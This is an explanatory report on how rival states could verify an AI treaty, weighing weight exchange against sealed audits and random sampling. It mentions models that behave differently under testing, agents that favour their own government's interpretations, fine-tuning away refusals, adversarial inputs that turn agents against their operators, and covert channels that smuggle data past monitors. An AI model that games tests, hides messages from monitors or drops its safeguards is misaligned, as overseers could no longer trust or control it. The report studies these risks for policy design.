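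*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes like this one, which leaves the outcome to whoever has more bargaining power. If bargaining failed, each country could cripple the other's AI data centres but would lose its own. The critique compares this arrangement unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, because radar can show that a country has launched missiles, while experts could disagree about whether the same research logs showed anything dangerous. A member of the Plan A team replied that they would welcome a better procedure, and that openness with case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation.

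### Would both sides sign?

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the scenario's writers individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Together these figures imply only about a 2–8% chance that the two countries adopt the deal and keep it largely intact for a decade. The project still calls Plan A the least bad plan it knows of.

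Past treaties give some reason to worry that an AI treaty could collapse. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before expiring in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

Friedman's main objection is that the United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still not accept the same deal. They could disagree about who should keep the technological lead, set the limits and inspect facilities with military links. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington is likely to reject it for those reasons. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

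If the United States expects to win the race, it may prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, in Prisoner's Dilemma terms. Friedman suggests that China may too, because its leaders might rather have a weaker AI industry under their own control than a stronger one that exposes sensitive research to foreigners. If either country has this preference, better verification would not make the treaty attractive to it.

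Supporters of Plan A admit that it would require large sacrifices. Planned Obsolescence says that the United States would have to give up a large part of its lead, and that its most powerful companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property. It says the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

The scenario assumes that China would sign because it was falling behind. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China will see itself that way, since it puts the American lead in AI models at only about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots. The Plan A team replied that whichever country is falling behind will have more reason to want a deal, so the United States may become more interested if China catches up. The deal would be easiest to sign if both governments thought they might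 lose, which could happen while neither was sure who was ahead. Under total research transparency, however, they would soon find out.

Plan A also describes less open versions. Under "filtered transparency", researchers and their computers would be inside a secure site, along with auditors from both countries. Weights could go to the data centres that run finished models, researchers could come and go, and the two governments would approve any reports before release. Under "algorithmic security", the researchers and auditors could not leave the site or send information out. In both versions the auditors could still check a limit on training runs, but outside experts could not catch what they missed. Under algorithmic security, each government would also have to rely on auditors who could tell it very little.

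Friedman would begin with smaller steps. The countries could notify each other of certain activities, let inspectors into declared civilian data centres under agreed conditions, and use the same tests for specific catastrophic capabilities. A and B's duties to declare training runs and test models are closer to these steps than to Plan A.

### Starting with models that anyone can download

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in June 2026, suggest that the two countries start with open-weight models such as DeepSeek-v4 and Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can already download. Researchers in either country can inspect and test these models without special equipment and without trusting the developers.

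Loke and Casper also think both governments want open-weight models to succeed. The US government's AI Action Plan endorses them as a source of innovation, and China treats them as central to its industrial strategy. A disaster involving an open-weight model could turn the public in both countries against such models. Loke and Casper propose that experts from the two sides meet regularly to share concerns and good practice. The group could later develop common standards for high-risk open-weight models, and perhaps limits on dangerous capabilities that would apply to private models too.

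Open weights are very useful for verifying that A and B comply with their testing duty. If A releases a model, B can download the file, compare its hash with the one A published and run the agreed test. If B says the model fails, A can repeat the test on an identical copy, and neither state has to let the other into a data centre.

However, this works only for models that their owners choose to release. Loke and Casper say that open-weight models have consistently been a few months behind the best private ones, so a treaty limited to open-weight models would leave out the models that states worry about most. A could release one model that passes the test and use another that B has never seen. Open weights are also poor evidence of whether a state has met its duty to declare training runs, because developers often keep the training data and code private, and the weights don't show how much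 computing power went into training.

The safety of a released model also depends on how others can modify it. Loke and Casper note that people with a limited computing budget can modify an open-weight model for harmful purposes, including biological and cyber attacks. If A releases a model that refuses to help with attacks, somebody else can train the refusals away. The agreed test would therefore have to show how the model behaves after a determined attempt to remove its safeguards. Partly for this reason, Plan A opposes releasing the weights of the most advanced models. It would publish the research but keep those weights secret, whereas developers of open-weight models often release the weights without publishing the research.

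Loke and Casper acknowledge that either government might be tempted to use safety standards to harm the other's industry. American officials already worry about China's leading role in open-weight models, and Chinese officials value these models partly because they reduce the effect of US chip export restrictions. Anyone can repeat a test on a public model, so a false claim about its score would be easy to expose. But it would be harder to stop a government from arguing for a test that its rival's models were likely to fail.

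### Agents that follow the treaty

The law article *Treaty-Following AI* focuses on a state's promise that its AI agents will not do certain things. It proposes that states build agents that follow instructions unless doing so would break a named treaty.

The article warns of agents that are loyal to a government but ignore the law. A human official ordered to break a treaty might refuse, leak the order or fear sanctions abroad. A loyal agent has no such reasons to hold back. It might even break the treaty without an order if it calculated that its government would benefit. A rival state would have trouble telling whether the government had ordered the breach, and might assume that it had. A government that meant to keep the treaty would then find it difficult to prove this.

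One way to build a treaty-following agent is to have an existing reasoning model work through whether an action is legal before it acts. For example, suppose state A's treaty with state B bans attacks on critical infrastructure but doesn't mention surveillance. If an official told A's agent to find every internet-connected control device in B's electricity grid, the agent would first work through whether the treaty allows this.

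1. The agent looks for ways in which the goal, or its plan for achieving it, might conflict with the treaty. Searching for the devices could be preparation for an attack.
2. It finds the relevant provision and considers plausible interpretations. "Attack" might cover any unauthorised access, or only actions that cause damage.
3. If the text is unclear, the agent consults other international law or the rulings of an arbitration body that the treaty names, and ranks the interpretations.
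4. It estimates the chance that the action would breach the treaty and compares this with the level of risk that the parties have agreed to accept. Suppose it estimates 30% and the agreed limit is 5%.
5. It refuses, and may suggest a lawful alternative. If the risk had been below 5%, it could have gone ahead.

Full legal analysis before every action would be slow and expensive. The article suggests that agents could save it for doubtful cases, reuse the reasoning of agents that had faced similar situations, or consult agents that specialise in common legal questions.

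AI models are already fairly good at some of this work. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock international court case for law students, where they received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect. Judges liked their organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker. In another set of experiments, Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law, which comes from what states do and regard as legally binding. The models described the correct method for identifying it but did not follow it, relying instead on a general search that included unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profits. So an agent's written reasoning may look legally sound but not reflect how it reached its answer.

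Training that rewards answers people like can also make a model agree with its user, so A's agent might favour interpretations that suit A. The article suggests that the parties could test the agents on many cases until both sides found their interpretations acceptable, even if nobody could confirm how the agents arrived at them. But such tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, and the article notes that some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

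*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the parties publish their agents' system prompts and full model specifications to ease suspicions of deliberate bias. The specification in this case would be the treaty itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have already published documents of this kind for their models. A would lose very little by publishing, because B would learn how A's agents were supposed to behave but almost nothing that would help B build a better model.

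The article accepts that this "creates new verification challenges", since each side would need to know that the other's agents were running with the published text and would continue to. This is a serious problem for a proposal that its abstract calls "verifiable". A could rewrite its agents' instructions without changing the published version, and the agents might not obey them anyway, so B would need other evidence that A was keeping its promise.

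For some duties, that evidence would be easy to get. If a treaty required A's agents to send B money or technology every month, B would notice when nothing arrived. Cyber attacks are much harder to trace to a culprit. A ban on using agents to automate AI research inside A's own networks would be harder still to check, because B might see no effect from a breach for a long time.

States would also need to decide which agents the treaty covered. If it applied only to certain government departments, A could give the forbidden work to another department. An agent might also reason that the treaty didn't bind it, since it was neither a party nor legally an agent of the state. The article suggests closing this second loophole by naming the registered models that the treaty covers.

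It also proposes treating an agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it. Influential rules from the International Law Commission, a UN body, already hold states responsible for their officials' conduct, even when the officials disobey instructions. If A and B applied the same principle to AI agents, B would still have to show that an attacking agent belonged to A, but not that A's government had ordered the attack.

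### What rivals have shown each other so far

Rivals have exchanged much less than these proposals call for. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures, modest steps states take to make misunderstandings less likely. One suggestion was to share system cards, in which developers describe a system's intended uses, limitations and safety test results. B could learn from a system card which tests A's developers say they ran and what they found. But the card doesn't contain the weights, so B couldn't repeat the tests on its own copy of the model.

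Anthropic and OpenAI went further in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. They gave each other access through their developer interfaces and relaxed some safeguards for the tests, but neither handed over weights. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well by comparison. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but gave more wrong answers.

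The exercise showed that competitors can learn about each other's models without having the weights. But it was much easier than checking compliance with a treaty, because both companies were American, had volunteered, and had made each other no promises they might want to break. They tested publicly available models, so the results gave no assurance about either company's unreleased ones.

The US government has tested Chinese models, but only those whose developers had already released the weights. According to The Wire China, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, for unsafe behaviour and compared them with American models. A Chinese think tank with government links has assessed 15 open-weight coding models in China for misuse and other risks. The two countries ran these tests separately and don't yet have the common standards that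 Loke and Casper propose.

Talks between the two governments have dealt with broader subjects. After a summit in Beijing earlier in 2026, they agreed to discuss AI further. US media reported that the summit's agenda included unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, but Loke and Casper note that neither government had officially confirmed this. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September could help one government warn the other about an agent that had escaped its control, but the government receiving the warning would learn only what the other decided to report.

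## The case against exchange: what a disclosed model gives away

Rivals have shown each other very little of their AI systems, and a state may refuse to show more even if it is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that access that proves a state's compliance can also help its rival defeat it. They call this the transparency-security trade-off and find that it obstructed arms control in three very different settings: Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

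Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, so inspectors who examined it properly would have learned how to get past his guards. Saddam had good reason to worry, since the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he still had weapons to hide. If state A refused to hand over its weights, state B could easily make the same mistake.

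### Two conditions for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A could secretly arm, and state B wants to check that it hasn't. The more access A gives B, the higher the chance $p$ that B would catch A if it cheated.

The first condition is the transparency requirement: $p$ must be high enough that A does better by complying. Suppose cheating is worth 10 to A if B misses it and costs A 5 if B catches it. A's expected gain from cheating is

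$$10(1-p) - 5p = 10 - 15p,$$

so A has no reason to cheat if $p$ is at least $2/3$.

The second is the security requirement: B must not learn so much that it would rather exploit A's openness than keep the deal. Suppose peace is worth 100 in total, and the two states can divide this however they like by making concessions. A expects to get 45 if it shuts the inspectors out and arms openly, so it won't accept less than 45. B expects to get 35 from a conflict or an arms race if it knows none of A's secrets, and $25p$ more with the access that A has given it. Together the two states need at least

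$$45 + 35 + 25p = 80 + 25p.$$

This is at most 100 if $p$ is at most 0.8, so any level of access that puts $p$ between 0.67 and 0.8 satisfies both conditions.

Now suppose A's secrets are twice as useful to B, so that access adds $50p$ to what B expects from a conflict. The second condition then requires $p$ to be at most 0.4, while the first still requires it to be at least 0.67.

| Chance that B catches A cheating | A's expected gain from cheating | Least the two states need if A's secrets are less useful | Least they need if A's secrets are more useful |
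| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 7 | 85 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 95 | 110 |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | 97.5 | 115 |
| 0.8 | −2 | 100 | 120 |
| 0.9 | −3.5 | 102.5 | 125 |

In the last column, every level of access that would stop A from cheating also pushes the total above 100. No deal is possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race. The numbers are illustrative, but the full model, which runs over many rounds, has the same two limits. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both states can arm and both inspect.

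They also proved that if access gave B no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however much A stood to gain by cheating, because A could give B more access until B was almost certain to catch any cheating. In this model, the temptation to cheat, which people often assume would make an AI treaty fail, raises the amount of access B needs, but it can't prevent a deal unless access also makes A less secure.

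The severity of the trade-off depends partly on how easily outsiders can see a violation. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They could not do the same for aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and only inspectors could have told whether they had.

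Whether a state accepts inspections also depends on what other secrets the inspectors would find. Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how little war material it had, which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to protect it against Germany. A state may similarly want to hide that its AI is worse than its rivals believe.

Outsiders cannot see a violation by inspecting a model's weights. Giving B the weights file to check A's compliance also gives B everything else the model can do.

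### What a rival could do with the weights

If A hands over a model's weights, B can run the agreed test, but B also gets the model. A may have spent months and a great deal of money on training, while B can copy a 200-gigabyte file in minutes. B would still need chips to run its copies, so A would keep some advantage if it had more of them, but A would lose any lead that came from the model itself.

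B could also retrain its copy. The computing power needed to train a given model is proportional to the number of tokens it processes. If A trained the model on 15 trillion tokens and B trains it further on 100 million, B uses only $1/150{,}000$ as much computing power as A did. This retraining could be enough to remove the model's refusals or adapt it to a military task. The treaty would then have given B the product of a training run that A had to declare, while B's own retraining would be far too small to declare.

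The weights would also make A's model easier to attack. B could calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use the results to construct an input that makes the model misbehave. It could do this on its own computers without A knowing, whereas with only black-box access it would have to find weaknesses by trial and error, and A could see the attempts. If A used the model to defend its power stations against hackers, B could test attacks until it found one that worked. B might even find a message that caused A's agents to attack it, and then accuse A of breaking the treaty.

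A could reduce these risks by replacing the model often, since an attack that works on one version may not work on the next. But B would then need the new weights to check that A was still complying.

Under total research transparency, the weights would stay secret, so B could not simply copy the model, but covert projects could still use the published algorithms. The AI Futures Project estimates very roughly that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. It accepts the greater leakage because it thinks keeping algorithms secret from a determined government is extremely difficult, and it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Its main safeguard is to slow the discovery of new algorithms so there are fewer to leak.

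That safeguard is important for a treaty based on a compute threshold. Suppose the limit is $10^{25}$ operations and training a dangerous model takes $2 \times 10^{25}$. If someone publishes a method that is four times as efficient, training the same model takes $5 \times 10^{24}$, and any state can do it without declaring the run. The published research would help inspectors understand declared runs, but it would also make undeclared runs more dangerous.

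### The cost of being predictable

Even if B never copied or attacked A's model, it could gain by predicting what the model would do. Suppose two companies submit sealed bids to build a bridge, and the lower bid wins. The bridge would cost company A 70 to build and company B 80, and A bids 85. If B has to guess A's bid, it might bid 90 and lose, leaving A with a profit of 15. But if an AI model prepares A's bids and B can run that model, B can see that A will bid 85 and bid 84. B then makes 4 and A makes nothing, although A could have built the bridge for less.

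Governments that use AI agents to negotiate would have the same problem. Suppose A's agent is negotiating how to divide 100 units of some resource and will accept any share of at least 30. If B doesn't know this, it might offer 50. But if B had the weights and the agent's instructions, it could test offers on its own copy until it found the lowest one the copy accepted, then make that offer in the real negotiation. A would get 30 units instead of 50. B would not need to understand the weights to do this, as long as its copy behaved like the original.

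FairBot, the program that cooperates once it has proved that the other program will, benefits from being readable. The other program can read it and safely cooperate, which leaves both owners better off. Bidders in a sealed-bid auction have no such deal to make, and a bidder can only lose if its opponent can read its program. States A and B play both kinds of game. They want to convince each other that their agents won't attack, but they also negotiate over trade and prepare for a possible war.

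Randomness can help in some of these situations. Suppose A's agents can closely watch only one of two power stations. If they choose by a fixed rule, B can work out which one they will watch and attack the other. If they choose with a fresh random number each day, B can learn from its copy only that each station has an even chance of being watched. Randomness helps less in a negotiation, because B could still learn the range of offers A's agent might accept.

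A could also disclose the weights but keep its agents' instructions secret, so that B would not know the lowest offer they were allowed to accept. But secret instructions could include an order to attack, so B would learn less about whether A was keeping the treaty.

### Better monitoring can also be better spying

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that disclosing much less than a model's weights can create the same trade-off. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a compute threshold, much like A and B's first duty, without having to show each other a model. Data centres would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips, and a jointly run office would compare those records with lists of chips and other evidence.

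The timing of the records might still show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in chip use might show how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is. An analyst who combined the records with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and published research might work out when the next model is due. B could also keep the records and analyse them years later with better AI, so A would have to guess what future systems might infer from them.

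Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to make arms control easier, because a state that can see more from outside needs less access. They credit satellites with making the first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms possible, after talks on a similar freeze failed in 1964. Daley accepts that new technology can have this effect, but points out that the analysis that helps B detect a banned training run also helps it discover A's other secrets.

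He thinks this could create a feedback loop. A fears spying and restricts its data, which leaves B less certain that A is complying. B's analysts may recover some of that certainty with better AI, but A then has more reason to worry about what they can infer. Opponents of the treaty in B's government use the remaining doubt to argue for a stricter standard of proof, and meeting that standard requires more access.

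Daley takes the political part of this argument from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During debates about a ban on nuclear tests, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was possible, but nobody could be sure how practical it was, because that depended on assumptions about geology and construction. Each side chose the assumptions that supported its position. Opponents of an AI treaty could argue the same way about a training run divided between many small data centres.

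Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment and procedures should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, so that A doesn't have to trust inspectors to ignore what they see. A should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Before a treaty relies on any monitoring method, experts should test what information it leaks, including what an adversary could learn by asking repeated questions and combining the answers with other information.

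Repeated questions can reveal a lot. Suppose a device in A's data centre reports to B only whether a training run used more than a certain amount of computing power. If B can choose the amount and ask again, it can halve the range of possible sizes each time. Ten questions would narrow the range by a factor of 1,024, and B would know the size of the run almost exactly. A filterable device would prevent this by answering only for the threshold in the treaty.

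Daley calls filterability against a hostile state a conjecture. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks, but not in a whole treaty system. No safeguard can control what a country's spies learn elsewhere. He expects filterability to slow the feedback loop but not end it. He also proposes joint technical testing before the two countries' negotiating positions harden, as a group of scientists did for the nuclear test ban. That group worked for two decades, which he thinks is far too long for AI.

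Exchanging weights fails Daley's test completely, because nobody knows how to hand over only the part of a model that shows it has passed. Supporters of sealed audits would instead run the test on the weights without giving them to B.

### Does more information make a race safer?

Even if A and B could reveal only how capable their AI systems are, knowing who is ahead could change how much risk each is willing to take.

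In a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, competitors race to build a powerful technology. Each has capability $x$ and chooses a level of safety $s$. Safety slows a competitor down, so its performance is $x - s$. The competitor with the best performance wins, and its technology causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

Suppose A's capability is 1.0, B's is 0.9, and each would rather take any risk than lose. B can abandon safety completely and reach a performance of 0.9. To stay ahead, A has to keep its safety level $s$ just below 0.1, so the chance of disaster is just over 90%. If B's capability is only 0.2, A can set $s$ just below 0.8 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls to just over 20%. When neither knows the other's capability, neither can tell how close the race is, and each has to balance the risk of losing against the risk of disaster. Armstrong,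 Bostrom and Shulman found that when the competitors are rivalrous enough, the overall danger rises as they learn more about their own capability and each other's.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that this depends on an extreme assumption. In the earlier model, a competitor with the slightest lead is certain to win, so two competitors who know they are close have a very strong reason to cut corners. Emery and colleagues add luck, so a small lead only somewhat improves the chance of winning. Cutting corners then achieves less, and competitors who know they are far apart spend more on safety. Those who know they are close still race dangerously, but unless the race is highly decisive, the added safety usually outweighs this danger, and public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer overall.

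They also assumed that the loser's technology can cause a disaster, whereas in the earlier model only the winner can cause one. This makes the race more dangerous whether or not capabilities are public, partly because each competitor is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. So the disagreement about information comes mainly from the models' different assumptions about how much a small lead is worth.

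It is hard to know which version better describes AI. Emery and colleagues point out that progress can come from more computing power or from better algorithms, so nobody can be sure that a small lead will last. But AI that speeds up AI research might turn a small lead into a large one. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and neither model includes a treaty that could limit how fast the competitors go.

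Both models also assume that competitors learn about each other's capabilities without changing them, but exchanging weights or algorithms would change them. In the example, the race is safest when B's capability is 0.2. If A then gives B a model that raises its capability to 1.0, the gap disappears and the race becomes as close as possible, which is the most dangerous case.

Bostrom raised a similar worry in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could leave developers so close together that none could adopt a safety measure that slowed it down without falling behind. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was more clearly beneficial. This favours exchanging model specifications and safety research over exchanging weights. Plan A answers that the treaty would limit the race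 directly, and that nobody would race to discover algorithms they had to share. That is plausible while the treaty lasts, but if it collapsed, the two countries would resume the race closer together than before.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

A state might be more willing to disclose information if its rival could commit not to exploit it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how this could work for computer programs that can read each other's code.

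They give an example of two countries on the verge of war over some territory. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong, so it may offer too small a share of the territory and provoke a war. Country 2 could let inspectors see its army, but they would also discover its weak point, which is in one of two places. Suppose country 1 would gain two points from a surprise attack on the right place and lose three from an attack on the wrong one. If it has to guess, it would lose half a point on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would be certain to gain two. A strong country 2 may therefore refuse the inspection, and the countries fight a war that accurate information about the army would have prevented.

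In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each country submits a program that reads the other's program before disclosing anything. Country 2's program discloses its information only if country 1's program will offer a fair share of the territory and leave the weak point alone. If country 1 submits any other program, it learns nothing and faces whatever punishment country 2 has prepared.

They proved a general result of this kind, known as a folk theorem. Any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it. This includes outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. The programs also don't need to filter information, since they can reach all these outcomes by disclosing either everything or nothing.

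DiGiovanni and Clifton's result answers Coe and Vaynman's objection in theory. The objection is that B can't commit to leaving A's secrets alone, and DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that it can. But they say current systems can't make such a commitment, and they present their result as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve.

Once B's government had the weights, it could give a copy to its intelligence service, even if B's program behaved as promised. Preventing this would require keeping the weights inside a machine that B could not open or copy from, which would be a sealed audit rather than an exchange.

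### What rivals have exchanged before

Rivals have nevertheless disclosed very sensitive information to each other. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the numbers, types and locations of the nuclear weapons covered by some of their treaties, including where their weapon bases were. They checked each other's reports with satellites and inspections. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest of these verification systems, so states can sometimes accept serious exposure and get reliable evidence in return.

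Negotiators of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles made the exposure tolerable by limiting inspections. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, but later decided it couldn't accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have seen too many American secrets. Under the final treaty, the Americans used a sensor at a Soviet factory that made both banned and permitted missiles. It could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. The Americans knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they considered that risk acceptable.

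Missile telemetry is the best precedent for sharing information about a design. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration back to its engineers. The 1991 START treaty required each country to broadcast these measurements and to give the other country recordings of them, along with the data needed to interpret them. It also banned encrypting the measurements, except in limited cases. Analysts could use them to check how heavy a load a missile could carry and how many warheads it released. Analysts could also learn something about how well the missile worked, which a military would normally hide.

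But neither country had to hand over its warhead designs or a missile that the other could fire. The closest AI equivalent would be detailed recordings of A's tests on its model. B would learn how the model had performed but could not run it, retrain it or try out an attack on it. The precedent supports sharing test records much more than it supports sharing weights.

In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. According to Daley, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of scientific calculation. Each inspection would also have been an opportunity to spy.

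The two governments never settled on a number between three and seven, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside, but it did not ban underground tests. Each country kept the other's inspectors away from its test sites, but both could go on testing there.

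START's negotiators had an easier task in one respect, because a test flight is a single event, and the other side could use a recording of it to check a specific fact about a missile without looking around a military site. The visits proposed in 1963 would have let foreign inspectors into places where they might have seen much else. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how such differences affect arms control. Daley cites their comparison of missiles in fixed silos, which are easy to recognise and monitor from outside, with biotechnology, where the same tank might produce beer, vaccines or weapons. He places AI in between. A large data centre is hard to hide, but it may be serving ordinary customers and intelligence agencies at the same time.

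Baker is optimistic that states could manage the secrecy problems of an AI treaty, but only if engineers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them. So even this relatively hopeful reading of the nuclear record gives little support to handing over a model.

Nuclear disclosures were also easier to stop. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* that Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a later treaty, a year after invading Ukraine. The United States could keep the information it already had, but a list of missiles and bases goes out of date as forces change. If A and B's treaty collapsed after they had exchanged weights, each would still have a working copy of the other's model.

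## The case for checking narrow claims without handing over the model

State B needs only the answers to a few questions, not State A's model, to find out whether A is keeping their treaty. Some researchers propose writing those questions into the treaty and building equipment that reveals only the answers, which would put Daley's filterability into practice.

Amodo, an engineering firm, is building equipment for this purpose. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of claims that a state might prove:

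- These chips are only running trained models (which engineers call inference), not training new ones.
- The model running on these chips is a particular one that has passed agreed tests.
- This training run is following agreed code and data.

The developer would keep its weights, its training and customer data, and unrelated details of its data centres private. Amodo doesn't consider the list final. It wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

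The second claim matches A and B's testing duty almost exactly. The first and third would help B check the training runs that A declares. None of the three covers what A's agents will do in the future, so this approach is least suited to checking the duty not to attack. B could check only whether a sample of the agents' past actions included an attack.

### A sealed audit, step by step

The most detailed proposal is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI. An explainer published in August 2026 nicknamed his design the Glass Perimeter. No one has built or tested the full system, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that experts would point out its flaws.

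Cankaya assumes that neither state will trust a chip the other could have altered. Researchers have sabotaged chips during manufacture by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He therefore proposes that each state rely on its own computers, with simple optical parts between them. The most important part is an optical splitter, which joins the glass cores of two fibres so that one signal comes out of both. It contains no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

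Suppose A runs a data centre, B wants to check it, and a user sends A's model a question.

1. The question enters and the answer leaves through a fibre that B's hashing computer monitors. This computer calculates a hash of each small slice of traffic without interpreting the contents.
2. The hashes travel to B through a splitter, so A receives the same signal. A calculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that B's computer is sending nothing else.
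3. A stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which records what each group of hashes represents, such as an answer to a certain request or a file download.
4. Later, B picks some hashes at random and requests an audit of them over a one-way link.
5. A puts the matching traffic, the model's weights and its settings into a sealed room inside the data centre. The room contains at least three sets of computers: one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one that a third party trusts.
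6. Each set confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, runs the model on the question again and compares the result with the recorded answer. It then checks whether the treaty allowed the work, for example by looking for the model on an approved list.
7. If the computers agree, a short signed verdict leaves the room through another splitter, so A can see everything that B receives.

B's computers handle A's weights, but the weights never leave A's building. A can't rewrite an old answer, because the new version wouldn't match the hash that B already holds. If A doesn't produce the traffic, it fails the audit. If the rerun gives a different answer, A may have lied about the model or some equipment may have failed. If the three sets of computers disagree with one another, no verdict leaves the building, and the states investigate.

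B may not have AI chips of its own that are both trustworthy and fast enough to run A's model. Cankaya would let B run the heavy calculation on ordinary AI chips that receive only the question. A small computer that B trusts would hold the recorded answer and compare it with the chips' output. A sabotaged chip could then produce a match only by doing the calculation correctly.

A might also do forbidden work in the data centre and hide the results in permitted traffic, perhaps by varying the timing of data packets or using spare fields in their headers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four colleagues, describes a device that evens out the timing and fills the spare fields with random numbers. Each state contributes to each random number and must commit to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can use the numbers to send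 a message. The device makes it hard for A to get the results out, though A can still do the forbidden work.

Guards and sensors would have to deal with other routes, such as radio signals and power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers could realistically limit these hidden channels to less than a few thousand bits per second, but not eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, a 200-gigabyte model would take about 50 years to leak out, but a 10-kilobyte plan for an attack would take 80 seconds. The scheme also covers only data centres that B knows about, a limit discussed in the next section.

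### How much can random checks rule out?

B would examine only a tiny sample of A's traffic, so it needs to know what a clean sample proves. Suppose a fraction $p$ of A's responses break the treaty and B checks $n$ responses at random. Each check has a chance of $1-p$ of landing on an innocent response, so the chance that all of them do is $(1-p)^n$. To find how much cheating a clean result rules out with 95% confidence, B sets this chance to 5%:

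$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 checks find no violations, B can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the responses break the treaty. If 10,000 checks find none, the limit falls to 0.03%. These limits don't depend on the total number of responses, so B needs no more checks for a huge data centre than for a small one.

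However, 0.03% of a billion daily responses is 300,000. If A's agents carried out a single attack that took 1,000 responses, B's 10,000 checks that day would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them. If the agents used 1,000 responses for attacks every day for a year, B would make 3.65 million checks and have about a 97% chance of catching at least one. Random checks can therefore catch a state that keeps serving an untested model to the public, but they would probably miss one that breaks the treaty once.

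Cankaya relies on deterrence to make up for imperfect detection, but if the chance of detection is 1%, A's loss from getting caught would have to be more than 100 times what the attack was worth to it.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation it examines. If it recognises only one in ten, 10,000 clean checks rule out a violation rate above 0.3%, which is 3 million responses a day. If it never recognises a certain kind of violation, no number of checks will reveal it. Checking that an answer came from an approved model is straightforward, because the rerun either matches or doesn't. Telling whether a piece of code was part of an attack is much harder, since a company testing its own security might use the same code.

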